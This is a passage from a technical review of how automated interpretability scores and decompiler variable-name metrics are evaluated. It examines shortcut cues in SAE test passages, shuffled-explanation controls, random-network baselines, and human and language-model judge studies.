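Chen also built items for 50 features with delphi, EleutherAI's current scoring software. By default, delphi no longer centres its passages, but it leaves another cue. In every inactive passage of 32 tokens, it marks the 25th token and at least one other. Only 4.3% of active passages have a mark on the 25th token, so a rule that answers yes when this mark is missing scores

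½ × (0.957 + 1) = 0.978

The count rule scores 0.944. Delphi's setting for centred passages works the wrong way round, so switching it on leaves the passages uncentred. Switching it off puts the strongest activation on the 25th token. Active and inactive passages then both have a mark there, and the first rule falls to 0.491. But delphi regularly marks the last token of inactive passages, and a rule based on that mark still scores 0.994, although Chen found this rule only after looking at the data.

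No language model has scored these delphi items, so the rules' scores cannot be compared with a model's. The fourth pipeline, the benchmark SAEBench, also centres its passages, but it uses them for detection and includes no marks in them, so a rule that relies on marks cannot be applied.

### Telling passages apart in simulation

Centring the passages also makes high simulation scores possible without the explanation. A rule that predicts 1 for the ninth token and 0 for every other token reaches an average correlation of 0.732 on the 500 GPT-2 features. The commercial model Jev, which had the explanations, reached 0.478 on 49 features from the same SAE. If a feature were equally active on the ninth token of 20 passages and inactive everywhere else, the rule would have a precision of 20/25 and a recall of 1, and its correlation would be about √0.8 = 0.89. The rule scores lower on real features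 because their activations vary in strength and extend to neighbouring tokens.

OpenAI's 2023 test sets combine a neuron's top passages with random ones, so a scorer can gain simply by telling the two apart. To separate this from finding the right tokens, Chen splits each activation into the average for its passage and the deviation from that average. The deviations in a passage add up to zero, so all products of an average and a deviation cancel, and the pooled correlation becomes

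r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

- r_w is the correlation between the real and the predicted deviations. It measures success within passages.
- r_b is the correlation between the real and the predicted passage averages, weighted by passage length.
- η² is the share of the variance in the real activations that comes from differences between passage averages, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions.

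A rule that predicts one value for a whole passage has η̂ = 1, so the first term is zero and the score is r_b η, which can't exceed η. Predicting each passage's true average gives a score of exactly η.

On 400 neurons from OpenAI's release, η averages 0.288, while GPT-4's published predictions average 0.160. OpenAI's files list each neuron's five top passages first, so a rule can score 0.227 without using any activation values by predicting "active" for every token in the first five passages and "inactive" for the rest. This rule scores higher than GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons, although Chen again chose it after seeing the data.

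GPT-4 didn't see the order of the passages, so it can't have used this rule. Most of its score also seems to come from finding the right tokens. Putting its average values (r_w = 0.143, r_b = 0.270 and η̂ = 0.296) into the formula gives about 0.13 for the first term and 0.02 for the second. These figures are approximate, because a product of averages isn't the average of the products.

The split matters more when comparing scorers. Jev averaged 0.197 on the same neurons and explanations, 0.037 more than GPT-4, but about three quarters of this lead comes from the second term. Jev is therefore only slightly better than GPT-4 at finding the active tokens within a passage. Their rank correlations, which ignore the size of the activations, are about equal (0.074 for Jev and 0.083 for GPT-4).

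A scorer can gain more from whole passages when the unit is active on more tokens. The earlier sample for the "stop" feature has five top passages with one active token each and five random passages, and its η is only 0.09. Neurons tend to be active on more tokens, so passage averages matter more for them.

Another way to remove this cue is to score on random passages only. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) did this as a check and found much lower scores than with top passages included. The SAE features still scored higher than the comparison directions, especially in early layers, so at least that ranking didn't depend on the top passages.

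### Did the scorers use the cues?

The explanation-free rules show what score is possible without reading the explanation, but the language models may not have used these cues. If they had followed the centre rule consistently, they would have scored 0.979 instead of 0.838.

For direct evidence, Chen looked at items where the centre rule gives the wrong answer. In the stored runs for the first 50 features, each of three language models had 16 such items. Eleven were active passages with no mark on the ninth token, and five were inactive passages with a mark there. The models correctly accepted nine, nine and ten of the active passages and rejected all five inactive ones. They therefore seem to have judged the text, though 16 items are too few to rule out some use of the cue.

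It is less clear whether the language models picked up on the number of marks. They did somewhat better on features where the count rule also did better, with a Spearman correlation of about 0.3, but that could also be because these features are active on fewer and more obvious tokens.

Even if the cues raise scores, they might raise all of them equally and leave the ranking of features unchanged. Chen tested this with Jev on 49 features. Jev's simulation scores on Neuronpedia's centred passages had a rank correlation of 0.512 with the scores of the centre prediction, so features with sharper peaks tended to score higher. But Jev's scores on the centred passages had a correlation of 0.732 with its scores on passages without the position cue. By a criterion Chen set in advance, the test didn't show that the cue changes the ranking.

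It didn't show that the order is safe either. The 95% interval for the difference between the two correlations runs from −0.52 to 0.06. Chen also applied the criterion to artificial scores that mixed the two influences. The criterion first indicated harm when the position cue had a weight of 0.6, so it could miss a moderate reordering. With only about ten passages per feature in the cue-free set, rankings are also uncertain for the reasons van der Ben and colleagues describe.

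A scorer trained on such items is more likely to learn the cues. Chen trained a small model on the centred passages of 360 features to predict which tokens are active, given the explanation. It scored 0.526 on 100 other features. A version trained without explanations scored 0.438, or 83% as much. This version still received the text, so it may have learned both which words tend to activate features and where the peak usually falls. The model given explanations scored only 0.193 on passages without the position cue.

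### Shuffled explanations

A more direct test is to give the scorer another feature's explanation and see whether the score falls. Like the chance line for variable names, this test keeps the items and the style of the texts the same and changes only which answer each text is paired with.

For a fair test, Chen removed the position cue by cutting passages so that the strongest activation falls at a random position. For each of 49 GPT-2 features, the set contains five of these active passages, each 64 tokens long, and five random passages. Predicting the centre token scores 0.003 on this set, and the best fixed position, chosen afterwards, scores 0.015.

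| Prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Jev, right explanation | 0.331 |
| Jev, shuffled explanation | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, right explanation | 0.194 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, shuffled explanation | 0.019 |
| Best position for each feature, chosen from the true activations | 0.171 |
| True average of each passage | 0.166 |

Both models clearly used the explanations. Of Jev's 0.331, 0.285 comes from within passages, so Jev was mostly finding the right tokens. Jev also beat the last two predictions in the table, which no real rule could make because they use the true activations. Llama's lead over the best position for each feature is too small to distinguish from chance.

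Jev scored lower on these passages than on Neuronpedia's centred ones for 44 of the 49 features. The position cue may explain part of the drop from 0.478 to 0.331, but the new passages are also nearly four times as long, and half of them are random, compared with a fifth in Neuronpedia's set.

Chen proposes two conditions that a score should meet before researchers use it to judge an explanation. The scorer must outperform every explanation-free rule tried on that test set, and shuffling the explanations must remove that advantage. The first condition seems too strict on items with strong cues. A scorer that judges only the text, not the marks' positions, could get 0.838 and still score below the centre rule. On Neuronpedia's centred passages, Jev's balanced accuracy for detection was 0.803 with the right explanations and 0.504 with shuffled ones, which is good evidence that it used them.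 Chen reports no shuffled control for the stored fuzzing runs, where it would be most useful.

An imprecise explanation can still pass the shuffled control. On the "stop" feature, the explanation "'stop' anywhere" would easily beat one about football positions, even though it is wrong about nine tenths of the cases it covers. The control can show that a scorer used an explanation, but near misses are still needed to show that the explanation is precise.

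### Repairing the test items

Each cue needs a different repair:

- For the position cue, researchers can cut passages at random distances from the strongest activation. Joining several centred passages into a longer one doesn't work, because the peaks stay in the middle of each piece. When Chen tried this, predicting those four positions scored 0.496 and Jev scored 0.476.
- For the mark cues, they can give each inactive passage the marks of a randomly chosen active passage of the same length. The distributions of marks are then equal, so by the formula above a rule that reads only marks has an expected score of 0.5.
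- For the passage cue, they can report r_w beside the pooled correlation.

Chen built the randomly cut passages but not the items with matched marks, so nobody yet knows how language models would score on those items. Matched marks also wouldn't supply the near misses that show when an explanation is too broad.

Researchers who cut new passages have to recompute the activations, which is easy to get wrong. Text given to a language model usually starts with a special token, and the first position produces unusually large values inside the network. When Chen left out the special token, these values moved to the first real word, which then received a median of 84% of the SAE's activation. The recomputed activations had a median correlation of 0.082 with Neuronpedia's, compared with 0.978 when the token was included.

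*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* adapts the existing tests to score a feature without a written explanation, which separates the quality of the feature from the skill of the explainer. The adapted tests can't replace the other scores for checking whether a particular explanation is right.

### Test passages the explainer had seen

The closest counterpart to duplicated code is an overlap Chen found while rebuilding delphi's sampling. The software restarts its random number generator from the same seed before drawing passages for the explainer and for the test, so for every feature, the explainer had already seen 10 of the 50 test passages with their activations. Chen mentions the overlap briefly and doesn't measure its effect on scores.

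The effect is probably much smaller than for variable names. A renaming tool can store its training code in its parameters and repeat the names exactly. The scorer in delphi was not trained on the test passages, and it gets information about the passages the explainer was given only through a sentence or two of explanation. The explainer can still fit the passages it was given too closely, for example by listing words that happen to occur in them.

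The share of repeated items is also smaller, at 20% if the 50 are all active passages, compared with 78% of the scored variables for DIRE. If a scorer accepts 90% of the active passages that the explainer saw and 70% of the others, it accepts 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 74% overall rather than 70%, which raises balanced accuracy by 0.02. For DIRE, the gap between the overall score and the score on unseen functions is 39 percentage points. The overlap is also easy to fix, since the software only has to exclude the passages it has already used.

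Drawing different passages wouldn't remove every copy, though, because web text contains near-duplicates, as code does. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, print three top passages for a feature that is active on the word "tasks", and two of them contain nearly the same sentence about earning a cryptocurrency by completing tasks. If one were shown to the explainer and the other used in the test, they would be a cross-set duplicate, much like a lightly edited library function.

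### Features of networks that have learned nothing

The feature for "tasks" comes from a network with random parameters. Heap and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, wanted to know whether explanation scores can tell such a network from a trained one. They used Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and compared these versions of each:

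- The trained model.
- Two randomised versions, in which random numbers with the same mean and variance replace the trained parameters. One version keeps the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input, and the other randomises these too.
- The model as it was before training began.
- A control, which is the trained model with a new random vector for every token each time it occurs. The word "small" then has no fixed representation, so there should be nothing to explain.

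They trained a separate SAE for each layer they examined and scored 100 features per SAE, using Llama 3.1 70B both to write the explanations and to score them. The fuzzing score here is the AUC, so 0.5 is again chance level.

Across model sizes and layers, the random networks scored much closer to the trained models than to the control, and in some layers their plotted averages nearly matched those of the trained model. In the largest model, 16 individual features from the trained version scored between 0.625 and 0.993, averaging 0.85, while five from the control scored between 0.464 and 0.565.

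The test also failed to detect poor SAEs. On the 1-billion-parameter model, Heap and colleagues trained an SAE with only two features for each dimension of the model's activity, instead of the usual 64, and let only four be active at once. Its reconstruction of the activity was clearly worse, but its explanations scored about as well.

### Why a random network can have describable features

One reply is that these features are easy to describe. A commenter in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, an online discussion of the result, points out that the features shown for the random networks are each active on a single token. "Active on this token" is the easiest kind of explanation to write and to apply. If a feature is active on "small" and is described that way, a high score is correct, whatever the network has learned.

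A simple model from Heap and colleagues shows how such features survive random parameters. Suppose the input *x* is a mixture of a few active items out of many, such as the identities of tokens:

*x* = *Dz* + noise

Here *z* lists the items, most of them zero, and the columns of *D* are their directions. A layer that multiplies *x* by a random matrix *W* produces

*Wx* = (*WD*)*z* + *W* × noise

The result is a mixture of the same items with new directions, *WD*, and an SAE can still find them. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, but random networks with such steps preserved this structure in small experiments and possibly strengthened it. The control lacks this structure because its tokens have no fixed directions to begin with.

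Heap and colleagues largely accept this reply. They don't claim that SAEs fail to find learned features in trained models, only that a high average score doesn't prove that they have. To look for a difference that the score misses, they measured how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. If *q*ᵥ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token *v* in its top passages, the entropy is

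H = −Σ *q*ᵥ log *q*ᵥ

which is zero for a feature active on one token only. In trained models, entropy rises from layer to layer, while in random networks it stays low. The features of the random networks also score worse as their entropy rises. Some features of the trained model combine high entropy with a high score. One in layer 20, for example, is active on parts of surnames such as "Jolie" and "Dunham", and its explanation scores 0.900.

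High entropy alone doesn't show that a feature is meaningful, since the control's features have high entropy and no meaning. But entropy and the explanation score together separate all three cases. Single-token features score well with low entropy, meaningless features score badly with high entropy, and only trained networks have many features that score well with high entropy. An average over all features mixes these cases together.

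Several of the explanations for the random networks are also worse than they needed to be. One feature is active on "Stark" in all three of its printed passages, which mention Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. The explainer's description was nouns for individuals or entities that possess something or have authority over it, although a feature active on only one word gives little reason to look for anything so abstract. A feature can therefore be easy to describe and still get a poor explanation.

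### Partly random SAEs

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the SAE instead of the language model. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, an ordinary trained model, while restricting part of each SAE to random values. For each version, GPT-4o mini explained 200 features and then sorted 50 active and 50 random inactive passages per feature, as in detection.

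In the most successful restricted SAE that Korznikov and colleagues tested, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. This SAE scored 0.87 or 0.88 (the paper gives both figures), compared with 0.90 for a normal SAE. They conclude that the score isn't enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because the restriction applies only to the decoder, W_dec, the matrix that holds the direction each feature contributes. An explanation describes when a feature is active. That depends on the encoder, W_enc, which the SAE could train freely. Even in the decoder, a cosine of 0.8 leaves up to 1 − 0.8² = 36% of a direction's squared length to be learned.

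The more relevant version has a random encoder in which training can change only the thresholds at which features become active. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, so detection distinguished it from a normal SAE. In earlier results from Paulo and colleagues, an SAE with entirely random weights had a median detection score of 0.54. The score therefore depends on whether an SAE has learned when to activate its features, but it is weak evidence about the directions those features represent or whether the language model learned them.

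## Whether the scores agree with human judgement and actual use

Analysts read recovered names to understand a program, and researchers read explanations to understand or change a model. A score is useful to them only if higher-scoring names or explanations help them do this better. A few studies have tested this with people, or by checking predictions based on the explanations against the model's behaviour.

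### Reverse engineers with and without recovered names

Yang, Grandel and colleagues (2025), in *A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations*, gave decompiled code to 40 people with reverse-engineering experience, including 30 students and nine professionals. Each participant saw four functions of at most 50 lines from open-source projects and answered two questions about each, such as what value a variable would have at a certain line. For each function, participants saw at random either plain Hex-Rays output or the same output with names and types from DIRTY, the successor to DIRE.

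DIRTY's names and types made no detectable difference overall. Yang and colleagues fitted a regression that allowed for question difficulty and participant skill, and estimated a change of −0.074 in the log-odds of a correct answer, with a standard error of 0.227. The 95% interval runs from 40% lower odds to 45% higher odds, so a useful benefit and a serious harm both remain possible. Participants with DIRTY's output took an average of 26 seconds longer per question, with an interval from 7 seconds faster to 59 seconds slower. DIRTY is therefore unlikely to save much time, at least on functions this short.

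Individual questions showed opposite effects that the averages don't reveal. One function, `postorder`, visits every node of a tree and calls another function on each. Participants had to say which of its three arguments was the tree, which was the function to call and which held extra data. DIRTY identified the tree correctly but mixed up the other two. It named the extra data `cmp` and gave it the type of a comparison function, and it named the real function `e`. Almost everyone with plain Hex-Rays output answered correctly, while nearly half of those with DIRTY's output got it wrong (*p* = 0.011). Participants who answered correctly said they had looked at which argument the code calls. Those who answered wrongly had mostly trusted the names and types.

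Participants with DIRTY's output took over three and a half minutes longer to reach the right answer on a question about another function. DIRTY had called a variable `ret` although the function never returns it, and Yang and colleagues suspect that readers searched the code for a return statement they had missed. DIRTY had also given a data structure the wrong layout, so the name may not be the only cause of the delay. More participants answered correctly with DIRTY's output on a function that joins two file paths, perhaps because DIRTY named the input string `str`.

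Participants still preferred DIRTY's names, by about one point on a five-point scale of how much each name had helped or hindered them. But people can misjudge what helps them. When working on a function that converts numbers to their two's complement (a way of writing negative numbers in binary), participants with DIRTY's output were faster and correct more often, yet many said its types had hindered their understanding.

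No group in the study saw the programmers' original names, so it is unknown whether names with a perfect score would have helped. The effect of the names is also hard to separate from that of the types, because DIRTY changed both together, and in `postorder` both were misleading.

Broader changes to the code may help more than names alone. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* cites a 2016 user study in which participants solved three times as many tasks when the decompiler transformed the code to make it more readable. *Decompiling the Synergy* describes a study in which 24 novices and 24 experts spent more than 109 hours in total analysing two programs, with language models available to help. The researchers found both benefits and harms, but the models did much more than suggest names.

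### Similarity to the original and performance

Yang and colleagues also tested whether people did better on functions where DIRTY's names and types were closer to the originals. They measured similarity with several automatic metrics, including BLEU, a machine translation metric that counts the short sequences two texts share, and codeBLEU, a version for code. Twelve expert programmers also rated the similarity, and their ratings agreed closely. The table shows the rank correlations between these similarity scores and participants' results on DIRTY's output. A useful measure would correlate negatively with time and positively with correctness.

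| Similarity to the original | With time taken | With correctness |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| codeBLEU | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| VarCLR | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Jaccard | 0.52 | −0.22 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| Experts' ratings of variable names | 0.26 | −0.12 |
| Experts' ratings of types | 0.11 | 0.05 |

In the paper's results, every similarity measure except BERTScore correlates significantly with answer time, but in the wrong direction, since greater similarity goes with slower answers. Only BERTScore has a significant correlation with correctness in the right direction. These results contradict the paper's key takeaway that similarity and comprehension had no significant correlation.

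These correlations are weak evidence in either direction, because they rest on only four functions. Each automatic measure gives one score per function, so all participants who saw the same function share that score. BLEU, codeBLEU and VarCLR have the same correlations to four decimal places, almost certainly because they rank the four functions in the same order. Unlike the regression, these correlations don't account for the difficulty of the questions. If DIRTY happened to do best on the function with the hardest questions, high similarity would correlate with slow and wrong answers even if the names helped.

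The statistical significance of the experts' ratings also looks overstated. The published *p*-values imply roughly 1,000 observations, but participants answered only about 140 questions on DIRTY's output, so the calculation probably counted each answer several times.

A fairer test would compare each function's similarity score with the difference DIRTY made on that function. It would need many more than four functions, and the researchers already had trouble finding qualified participants.

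The `postorder` question suggests one reason why similarity might not predict performance. For most measures, Yang and colleagues joined all the names and types in a function into one text and compared it with the original function's text. Jaccard similarity hardly changes when two names in such a text are swapped, but a reader who trusts the names will confuse the two arguments. Matching each variable separately, as exact match does, would count both names as wrong.

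### People as judges of explanations

Bills and colleagues had contractors write and rate explanations. The raters preferred explanations with higher simulation scores, which supports using the score to choose between two explanations of the same neuron. But a rater can prefer the better of two poor explanations, so a preference doesn't show how accurate an explanation is.

Human ratings also depend on which inputs the raters see. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* says that earlier human studies asked only whether an explanation matched the inputs that activate a neuron most. Raters who see only those inputs would approve of "'stop' anywhere" for the "don't stop" feature, since every passage would contain the word. Simulation on top passages also misses explanations that are too broad, so its agreement with such ratings would be little evidence of precision.

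Human ratings are noisy, and collecting more of them costs money. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) therefore uses a model to select the most informative inputs from the whole range of activations, so that people have to rate fewer inputs.

Paulo and colleagues found that human-written and machine-written explanations got similar detection and fuzzing scores. This comparison tests how well people write explanations. To test whether people agree with the scorer, researchers could ask them the same yes-or-no questions about the same passages and explanations.

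### GPT-4's best explanations on new sentences

Huang, Geiger and colleagues, in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked explanations against new sentences instead of opinions. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose explanations had simulation scores of at least 0.8. They then built two sets of sentences for each neuron:

- To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each in a sentence. They counted how often the neuron was active on them.
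- To measure recall, they searched a large body of text for passages that activate the neuron. GPT-3.5 then judged whether the active words fit the explanation.

The researchers checked the sentences by hand and found more than 95% valid. GPT-3.5 made most of its mistakes on explanations about spelling, because it receives text as tokens and has no direct access to letters. A simple program handled those cases instead.

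Average precision was 0.64 and average recall 0.50. On average, a neuron was inactive on 36% of the words its explanation covered, and half of the words that activated it were outside the explanation. For example, GPT-4 explained one neuron as "days of the week", but it was active on "Wednesday" and not on "Thursday", and it was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Another neuron, supposedly for colours, was active on "violet" and "pink" but not on "magenta".

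The explanations still contain real information, since their average F1 was 0.56, compared with 0.00 for explanations paired with random neurons. But within this group, explanations with higher simulation scores didn't tend to be more accurate. The correlation between simulation score and F1 was −0.1. This may be partly because all the simulation scores were between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation is harder to detect over such a narrow range.

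Two choices in the test affect these error rates. First, a neuron counts as active at any value above zero, so a faint response to an unrelated word lowers recall as much as a strong one. Simulation scoring, by contrast, gives more weight to strong activations. Second, the 20 words for each explanation count equally. Missing "magenta" lowers a colour neuron's precision as much as missing "red", although "red" is far more common in ordinary text. The figures are probably harsher than an average over ordinary text would be, but they better suit a researcher who wants to rely on an explanation for every word it covers.

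### Changing the activations

An explanation can predict a neuron's activity accurately even if the neuron plays no part in the behaviour of interest. Huang and colleagues tested for this by changing activations and looking at the model's output. For a neuron explained as "years", the test would work as follows:

1. Give the model the text "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation.
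2. Give it "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one.
3. Check whether the model now answers 2001 instead of 2024.

If the neuron carries the year that the model uses for its answer, the answer should change to 2001. The score is the share of pairs for which the output changes as expected. The test uses only tasks that the model solves perfectly without interference, so a failure can't be due to the model being unable to do the task.

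They expected that many neurons might work together, so they changed groups of neurons at once. The tasks involved numbers, verbs, places and expressions of time; examples include converting miles to kilometres, putting a verb into the past tense and naming a country's capital. For each task, they ranked the neurons by how well GPT-4's explanations linked them to the concept, then changed a growing share of them, starting from the top.

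On most tasks, neurons chosen by their explanations changed the output about as often as neurons chosen at random. The neurons chosen for numbers did better than random, but far worse than neurons chosen by their activations. For that comparison, the researchers looked for neurons that were strongly active on relevant words and weakly active on others. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons in this activation-based ranking accounted for 80% of the effect.

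The success of the activation-based list shows that some neurons did matter, and that choosing neurons by their explanations missed them. If no choice of neurons had worked, the explanations might have been correct descriptions of neurons that don't matter. The comparison somewhat favors the activation-based list, which was built with words from the test itself. The list is still a realistic standard for someone who wants to edit a model, since recording activations is easy.

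Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron was enough to change the output as expected. They conclude that single neurons are probably the wrong unit for explaining what a model does. Their results don't cover SAE features.

### How good the answer keys are

Scores that compare a recovered name with the programmer's name are limited by how good the programmer's name is. In the `file_mmap` example, these scores all rate `ret` above `buf`, although `buf` is probably more informative. `ret` is also ambiguous. In `file_mmap` it holds the value that another function returned, but the participants with DIRTY's output seem to have thought it was the value that the current function would return. A tool could therefore match the programmer's `ret` exactly and still slow readers down.

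Human ratings of similarity don't show whether the original name was a good one. The twelve experts in the decompiler study compared DIRTY's names with the originals, and the developers in IdBench judged whether one name could replace another. To test the quality of the original names, researchers could mix them with a tool's names, hide where each came from, and have people rate them or use them to answer questions. They could also accept several reference names for each variable, since Feitelson and colleagues found that two people rarely choose the same name.

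A feature's recorded activations are a more reliable standard than a programmer's taste, but they show only whether an explanation predicts when the feature activates. Readers usually want to know what the feature does. Huang and colleagues point out that a neuron in the first layer may detect a number while one in a middle layer compares two numbers. The explanation "numerical values" could predict the activations of both and would then score highly for both, but it describes only the first neuron's role.

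The explanations are often vague. More than 30% of those for GPT-2's neurons contain the words "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could include all Italian food or only the ingredients of a pizza. Another describes "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether the neuron should also be active on question marks. A scorer has to pick one reading to make its predictions, so its score may not apply to the reading a person has in mind. Huang and colleagues suggest using a programming language or another notation with exact rules. This would remove the ambiguity, but the explanations would lose much of their appeal because not everyone could read them.

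### Language models as judges

Language models can rate names far more cheaply than people can. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 1,632 names from 500 functions to evaluate their renaming tool, GenNm. GPT-4 received each function with the programmer's names, along with a list of predicted names. It summarised the function, then scored each predicted name from 1 to 5 on two questions: whether it suited the context and whether it described the variable accurately. More than half of GenNm's names scored at least 4 on both, and GenNm did better than VarBERT.

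Such a judge can recognise that `wait_sec` and `timeout` mean much the same, although they have no words in common. But it is shown the programmer's names while it rates, so faults in those names probably distort its ratings, and it would tend to mark `buf` down for differing from `ret`. To justify using GPT-4, Xu and colleagues cite earlier work on summaries of decompiled code, where its ratings agreed with people's better than automatic measures did. That result may not hold for names, because a name may be a single word, while a summary has several sentences that a judge can check against the code.

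*A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* used Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge, without giving it the reference names. It rated code from 1 to 5 without being told whether the code came straight from Ghidra or had been improved by a language model. Ghidra's output averaged 1.46 for overall usefulness, and the improved version averaged 4.89. The author reports that readability scores stayed near the maximum even when the improving model had worked from scrambled placeholders. That model must have guessed some of what the scrambling removed, and a reader of the polished code would have no warning.

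This doesn't prove that the judge was wrong about the names. There may have been no difference to find, since scrambling the placeholders didn't measurably change how similar the model's names were to the originals either. The results for familiar and new functions are more worrying, because name similarity improved only about half as much on the new functions, yet the judge rated the improved code just as highly, at 4.92. A readability score doesn't show whether a clear name is the right one, and scores near the top of the scale leave little room to separate good from very good.

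The author also compared the judge with one volunteer, who had no experience of reverse engineering and didn't know the hypotheses. Both rated 20 pairs of functions:

| | Volunteer, Ghidra | Volunteer, improved | Judge, Ghidra | Judge, improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity of names | 2.05 | 4.60 | 1.10 | 4.65 |
| Clarity of structure | 3.65 | 4.25 | 3.15 | 4.50 |
| Usefulness of comments | 1.45 | 4.90 | 1.00 | 4.85 |
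| Overall usefulness | 3.00 | 4.25 | 1.30 | 4.75 |

The volunteer and the judge ranked the code similarly, with a correlation of 0.77 for overall usefulness, but the judge's ratings showed an improvement 2.8 times as large as the volunteer's. Most of the disagreement is about Ghidra's output, which the volunteer rated moderately useful and the judge rated nearly useless. One person's ratings can't settle which was right, especially as the volunteer gave the same rating only a quarter of the time when rating four pairs again. Anthropic also made both the judge and the model whose code it rated, so the judge might favour a familiar style. The author recommends checking judges against people on the size of a difference as well as on the ranking.

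When explanations are scored by simulation, detection or fuzzing, by contrast, the language model doesn't judge the explanation itself. It makes predictions that are checked against the recorded activations. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a similarly narrow task and could check its output by hand. Asking a model to rate an explanation from 1 to 5 would remove this check, and a fluent but overly broad explanation might well get a high mark, as readable code with uncertain names did.

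Researchers could test a judge of names by swapping two correct names in a function, the error that misled readers of `postorder`. If the judge's rating hardly falls, it is judging style. They could also score names the way they score explanations, by giving a language model the renamed function and having it answer questions with known answers. Xu and colleagues did something similar when they had ChatGPT summarise functions, and they report that its summaries were more accurate with GenNm's names. The model should also answer the same questions with the original placeholders and with wrong names, because it may be able to answer them from the code alone.
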